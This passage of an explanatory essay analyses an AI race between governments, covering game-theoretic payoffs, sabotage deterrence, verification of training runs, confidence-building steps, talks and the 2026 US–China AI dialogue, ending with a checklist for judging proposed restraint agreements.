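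*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that trade safety for speed while developing a dangerous military technology, where a disaster would affect all of them. In the model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Learning each other's capabilities can reduce or increase the danger, because states that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover they are close have more reason to cut corners. This fits the rocket experiment, in which narrow leads prompted strikes and hiding the arsenals prevented many of them.

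*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also provides some direct evidence of how people behave when they fall behind. In the experiment, 338 online participants played companies in a two-player race. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps a round, and safe development moved them one step. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front won a prize, but every unsafe choice raised the chance that a winner would lose everything.

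Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so or when they had fallen behind. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. If governments also respond mainly to their rivals, a greater danger of disaster may restrain them less than the calculation implies. The evidence for this is weak, however. The findings about rivals and position came from exploratory analyses after the planned hypotheses had failed. Participants were also not in a prisoner's dilemma, because the risk fell only on the player who took it and players earned more per round when both chose unsafe development than when both chose safe development.

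### Sabotage

A government that fears being left behind can try to stop its rival instead of racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a deterrence strategy on this option, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Major powers can already threaten each other's AI projects, for instance with cyberattacks. If each expects the other to sabotage a bid for dominance, neither has much reason to make one.

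In the example, a credible threat of sabotage lowers T, because a sprint may fail, and raises S, because the restrained side can defend itself. Suppose it halves the threshold's effect on each, so that T is 27 and S is −20. With δ at 0.855 and no fear of disaster, the required confidence falls from 89% to 57%, but restraint is still not risk-dominant.

Sabotage may also start a war. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence promising but warn that it risks military escalation and is unlikely to halt progress permanently. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which they regard as dangerously unstable. Governments facing such threats would have a reason to protect and hide their projects, which would weaken the deterrent.

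A race could lead to war even without a formal policy of sabotage. In the model from *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a state that is behind may start a preventive conflict because it fears how the leader would use a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war. This danger gives a government deciding whether to race a reason for restraint. But Katzke and Futerman point out that a government that already expects its rival to cross the threshold may see a limited attack as the lesser danger.

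### Restraint, sprinting and hedging

The payoffs that these works assume lead to different behaviour:

| Work | Main assumption about payoffs | Behaviour that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint | Restraint, if each side trusts the other enough |
| *Some Simple Economics of AGI* | Only relative capability counts | Early sprinting with little safety work |
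| Abraham and colleagues | Being first pays more, but being second also pays | Sprinting, unless the perceived risks are large |
| Roussel and colleagues | The winner's safety decides whether both sides suffer catastrophe | Restraint, sprinting, or a sprint by the laggard alone |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Disaster affects everyone, and small leads may be decisive | Less safety in close races |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | A rival can sabotage a sprint | Restraint under threat, with a reason to hide projects |

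A government unsure which assumptions are right may hedge. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. These measures reduce the exploitation loss in the calculation.

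Hedging can undermine restraint. Suppose that each government gives up 1 point a round to prepare, which reduces R from 10 to 9 and raises S from −40 to −20. If both prepare in secret, each still expects to gain 40 by sprinting against a rival it believes to be unprepared. With δ at 0.95, these preparations lower the required confidence from 34% to 27%. With δ at 0.855, however, restraint stops being an equilibrium, because mutual restraint is worth slightly less while the expected gain from sprinting is unchanged.

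If both governments prepare openly, each can expect to gain less from a sprint. With T at 27, restraint is again an equilibrium at the shorter horizon, and the required confidence is 68%. So defensive preparations encourage restraint more when the rival can see them and can tell that they are defensive.

Secret preparation for a sprint is more dangerous. It lets a government profit from betraying its rival or respond quickly if the rival betrays it, so it will appeal to any government that doubts its rival but does not yet want to race. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a superintelligence project could stay secret, because it would leave traces in energy use, supply chains and researchers' activities. A rival that found these traces could not easily tell a precaution from the start of a sprint, and would trust the government less just when it was deciding whether to race.

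## What would make restraint less risky

Few governments could be 89% sure that a rival would pass up a decisive advantage. But the 89% threshold in the example depends on the payoffs and the time horizon, both of which governments can partly change. Some changes lower the threshold much more than others.

### Finding cheating sooner

A round lasts as long as a government can race before its rival finds out and responds. The example assumed half a year, with T = 40, R = 10, P = 4, S = −40 and δ = 0.855. Compared with restraint, racing earns a government 30 points more in that round if its rival holds back and 44 more if its rival races. If the rival could respond after three months, these advantages would halve, to 15 and 22. The future cooperation that a betrayal destroys would still be worth about the same (37 points instead of 35), because its value depends on how long the rivalry lasts,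 not on how often the two sides check on each other. Restraint would then gain about 22 points against a restrained rival and lose 22 against a racing one, so the required confidence would fall from 89% to about 50%. It would fall to about 27% if the rival could respond after six or seven weeks.

The formula gives the same results if the payoffs per unit of time stay the same and only δ changes. Shortening each round from six months to three raises δ from 0.855 to an equivalent 0.925, and the expected number of later rounds from about six to about 12.

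Faster detection helps much only if the damage from cheating builds up steadily. A single undetected step, such as one large training run, might instead bring the whole gain of 30 and the whole loss of 44, however soon the rival finds out. Halving the detection time would then lower the required confidence only from 89% to 87%, and halving it again would lower it to 85%. Inspectors would have to catch the preparations, because finding the step afterwards would be too late to prevent the loss.

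Detection also has to lead to a response. A government that learns of a breach within a week but needs five months to restart its own programme is still exposed for more than five months. It may want to keep staff and equipment ready, though its rival could mistake this for preparation to sprint.

Checking more often can even do harm if the evidence is poor. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) showed in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* that patient partners who observe each other imperfectly can find it harder to cooperate if they receive information and react more often. A month of ambiguous signs is weaker evidence than a year of them, so a government that reacts every month will wrongly punish its rival more often.

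### Checking AI training

Governments would need a way to see what their rivals are training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed monitoring training through the specialised chips that large runs require. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep records that let an inspector confirm which training run had produced the snapshot, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build a hidden stock.

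Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described six largely independent methods of verification, including security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and programmes that encourage staff to report violations. A cheater would have to defeat all six. But Baker and colleagues acknowledged that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been through serious attempts to defeat them, so governments could not simply adopt them.

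These proposals mainly cover work that uses thousands of chips. They would reveal less about a better algorithm or a government's secret use of a finished model to speed up its research. If either could take a government past a decisive threshold, checks on training would miss the most important step.

Inspections can also reveal how a rival's models work, which may help the inspector's government sprint later and so raise T. When three-month detection lowers the required confidence to 50%, raising T from 40 to 50 would push that confidence back up to 57%. Inspections could also reveal that one side has a narrow lead, which was dangerous in the rocket experiment.

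One solution is a device that reports only whether the operator has followed the rules. The inspected government would need to be sure that the device was not also copying its models, and the other government would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with it. Engineers from both sides could design and test such a device together, but governments near a threshold may not have enough time.

### Starting with smaller steps

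Two governments can start with a limited agreement and extend it if both comply. Suppose that in the first half-year they restrain only a quarter of the work the full agreement would cover. A government that cooperates alone then loses 11 points instead of 44, and one that races alone gains 7.5 instead of 30. If a rival that complies with the limited agreement will also keep the full one, the required confidence for the first step is only 28%.

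The low figure for required confidence depends on the prospect of larger gains later. If the governments kept to a quarter of the work permanently, every gain and loss would be a quarter as large, and the required confidence would still be 89%.

The second step is the original game again, so each government must now be 89% confident. Compliance in the first step raises a government's confidence only to the extent that insincere rivals would have broken the limited agreement. If a government starts by thinking that its rival is equally likely to be sincere or to be planning a sprint, compliance would raise its confidence to 89% only if about seven out of eight insincere rivals would have broken the agreement.

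Most governments that plan to sprint would have good reason to wait. Sprinting during the limited agreement gains such a government 9 points over a mutual race, while complying first and sprinting when the full agreement begins gains it about 32. A small first step is therefore safe partly because it requires little, but for the same reason, compliance reveals little about the other side. *Building Trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) studies this kind of gradual trust-building, in which a player who does not know whether a partner is trustworthy can start with small stakes.

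Governments can learn more from a small step if it would set back a would-be sprinter more than a sincere partner. Shutting down a group of chips suited to a secret training run does this better than publishing a safety policy. Taking several steps of increasing size also gives governments more chances to catch a cheater. But each step delays full restraint, and in the example the contest lasts only about six more rounds on average.

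### Changing the payoffs

The next table shows how other measures would change the required confidence. The sizes of the changes are illustrative, like the original payoffs.

| Measure | Change | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89% |
| Protection for the side left behind | S rises from −40 to −20 | 82% |
| Shared benefits from restraint | R rises from 10 to 12 | 70% |
| A penalty on a lone racer | T falls from 40 to 20 | 63% |
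| A lone racer pays the penalty to its victim | T falls to 20 and S rises to −20 | 49% |
| Payment to the victim, shared benefits and three-month detection | All of these changes | 21% |

Stronger cyber defences or guaranteed access to the other side's AI systems could protect the side left behind. Such protection reduces the exploitation loss, but it can undermine restraint if it also makes a mutual race less harmful. In the example, raising the mutual-race payoff P from 4 to 5 is enough to stop restraint from being an equilibrium, because the race that followed a betrayal would no longer be bad enough to deter it. Protection should therefore help a government that has kept the agreement without also helping one that has broken it.

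A penalty reduces the temptation to sprint, but even one that removed the whole 30-point gain would leave the required confidence at 55%, because the government that held back would still lose 44 points. Penalties work better when the money or equipment goes to the victim, as the table shows.

Enforcement is difficult because, if crossing the threshold really gives a government an advantage others cannot counter, nobody can punish it afterwards. The penalty has to take effect before the government crosses, or come from something it has already handed over. Other countries that supply chips or chipmaking machines could agree in advance to stop deliveries after a breach. They would need reliable evidence of the breach, since a false accusation would punish a government that had kept its word, and suppliers might also hesitate to give up the sales.

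Shared benefits raise the reward for mutual restraint, and they have a large effect for their size because they recur each round. One extra point a round lowers the required confidence from 89% to 78%. A one-point penalty on sprinting makes little difference because it counts only once. Trade also made strikes much less common in the rocket experiment.

Two governments might share the use of AI systems for medicine or split the income from them. But sharing the technology itself may make it easier for each of them to sprint. A promise that the winner will share later is weaker than sharing from the start because, as with penalties, it would not bind a government with a decisive advantage.

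Even the combined package leaves δ only 0.125 above the risk-dominance threshold, short of the margin of about 0.2 that was associated with high cooperation in the laboratory. With the original payoffs, better detection could not raise the margin above 0.075, because the threshold is 0.925 and δ cannot exceed 1. Governments that want a wide margin would therefore have to change the payoffs as well as the speed of detection.

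### What talks can and cannot do

In the laboratory, messages before play raised cooperation from almost no players to almost all of them without changing the payoffs. In *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), the theorist Robert Aumann gave a reason to doubt that talks should work so well, using a game in which two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 8 and the cooperator gets 0.

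Suppose Alice promises Bob that she will cooperate. Whether or not she means it, she gains if he believes her and cooperates. His cooperation raises her payoff from 0 to 9 if she cooperates, and from 7 to 8 if she defects. She would make the promise either way, so Bob learns nothing from it. He still needs to be 87.5% confident that she will cooperate before he does, almost as confident as in the AI example.

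The objection does not apply to every game that depends on trust. In Skyrms's stag hunt, a player who intends to hunt hare gets 3 whatever the other player does, so has no reason to lie. In the AI example, however, a government that intends to sprint has a much stronger reason to lie than Alice does, because it gets 40 points in the first round if its rival believes its promise and 4 if the rival races too.

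In experiments, people cooperate after talking more often than the objection predicts. In Andres's game with the large exploitation loss, a player who planned to defect also gained by being believed, yet 70% of participants cooperated after talking. Some people dislike breaking a promise, and a conversation can also show that the other player understands the game. Talks between governments can show this too, but leaders who think their country's survival depends on winning may feel less bound by their word than students playing for small sums.

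Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, work out when talk can help even if nobody minds lying. Two states each decide whether to acquire new weapons, and each knows its own preferences but not the other's. Nearly every kind of state would prefer that neither armed, but would arm if it expected the other to. There is a small chance that a state prefers to arm whatever the other does.

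Under some conditions, fear that the other state is one of the rare aggressive ones makes both states certain to arm. The fear spreads from slightly reluctant states to more reluctant ones, as in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model. But if the states can exchange messages first, and aggressive states are rare enough, there is also an equilibrium in which an arms race almost never happens. Exchanging messages does not guarantee this outcome, because the states could still ignore them and arm.

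The result depends on both states being very likely to prefer mutual restraint to arming alone. In the AI example, a government certain of its rival's restraint gains only 5 points over the whole contest by restraining itself. A small difference in how it values a mutual race, or in how long it expects the contest to last, would make it race whatever its rival promised. The chance that a rival always prefers to race is therefore not small, so talks alone are unlikely to be enough. In the Pittsburgh experiment, messages likewise did little when players had almost nothing to gain by keeping a promise.

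Talks would be more useful alongside measures that make restraint clearly worthwhile, and they can help governments arrange those measures. An offer to admit inspectors is more informative than a promise, because a government with something to hide has much more to lose from inspections than one that intends to comply.

### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry announced that the United States and China had held their first dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations (Yicai, *在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026). After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to hold further talks (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The American name for the dialogue uses "super intelligence" because President Donald Trump prefers that term to "AI".

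*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two official announcements, which are nearly the same apart from the name. Both provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and another exchange by the end of November.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the dialogue would be on 27 November, but the report was published before that date and does not confirm that the round took place.

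Public statements also did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the leaders met. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo argued that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He thought the channel could survive periods of tension if both sides protected sensitive information.

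According to Bessent, Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work in practice.

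Neither government has committed to slower AI development in these talks. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). He was more open to limited rules after meeting Xi. He said both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, but also that "whoever wins SI wins" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*), which comes close to describing a decisive threshold.

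Xi has put more emphasis on safeguards. Daily Sabah reports that he called for AI to remain under human control, with laws, technical monitoring, and early warning and emergency response systems. A government could adopt all of these safeguards while trying to develop AI as fast as possible.

The incident channel would mainly reduce misunderstandings. If an AI system in one country accidentally broke into a hospital's network in the other, a prompt explanation could stop the second government from treating it as a deliberate attack. The channel would do little to shorten detection time, because a government secretly breaking an agreement would not report itself. It could still gradually raise each side's confidence in the other if both reported incidents they would have preferred to hide.

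Sharing ways to test models might eventually have a larger effect. If both governments concluded from the tests that a mutual race could end in disaster, each would lower its estimate of P and need much less confidence that the other would hold back. But a government could also conclude from the tests that its systems were safe enough to race with, and sharing results could reveal which side was ahead.

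The understanding on military AI could slightly reduce the exploitation loss, because the side left behind would have less reason to fear an attack launched by a machine. It has no written terms and no means of checking compliance, so it has probably had little effect so far.

American chip restrictions also affect the calculation. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The tighter controls make a Chinese sprint less likely to succeed and so lower China's T. They may also convince China that the United States is trying to win, and so make it less confident in American restraint. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official,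 told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up.

So far, the steps mostly affect accidents and what each government believes about the other. None sets a limit on AI development, so inspectors have nothing to verify yet, and none provides for penalties or compensation. The two governments could use the dialogue to negotiate such measures, but McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

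### A checklist for a proposed restraint

An analyst can put these questions to any proposal, using a range of plausible payoffs and a separate calculation for each government:

1. If each government were certain that the other would comply, would it comply too? If not, no amount of trust will make the agreement hold.
2. How long could a government cheat before its rival found out and responded effectively, and could it cross a decisive threshold in that time?
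3. How much would a government lose by complying alone, and who would protect or compensate it?
4. How confident does each government need to be? The higher of the two figures matters more.
5. What evidence does each government have about the other, and would a rival that planned to cheat have behaved differently?
6. Could an accident or a faulty inspection look like a deliberate breach, and how would the two sides clear it up?
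7. Could a third country reach the threshold while these two held back?
8. Would the answers still be favourable if one government fell slightly behind?
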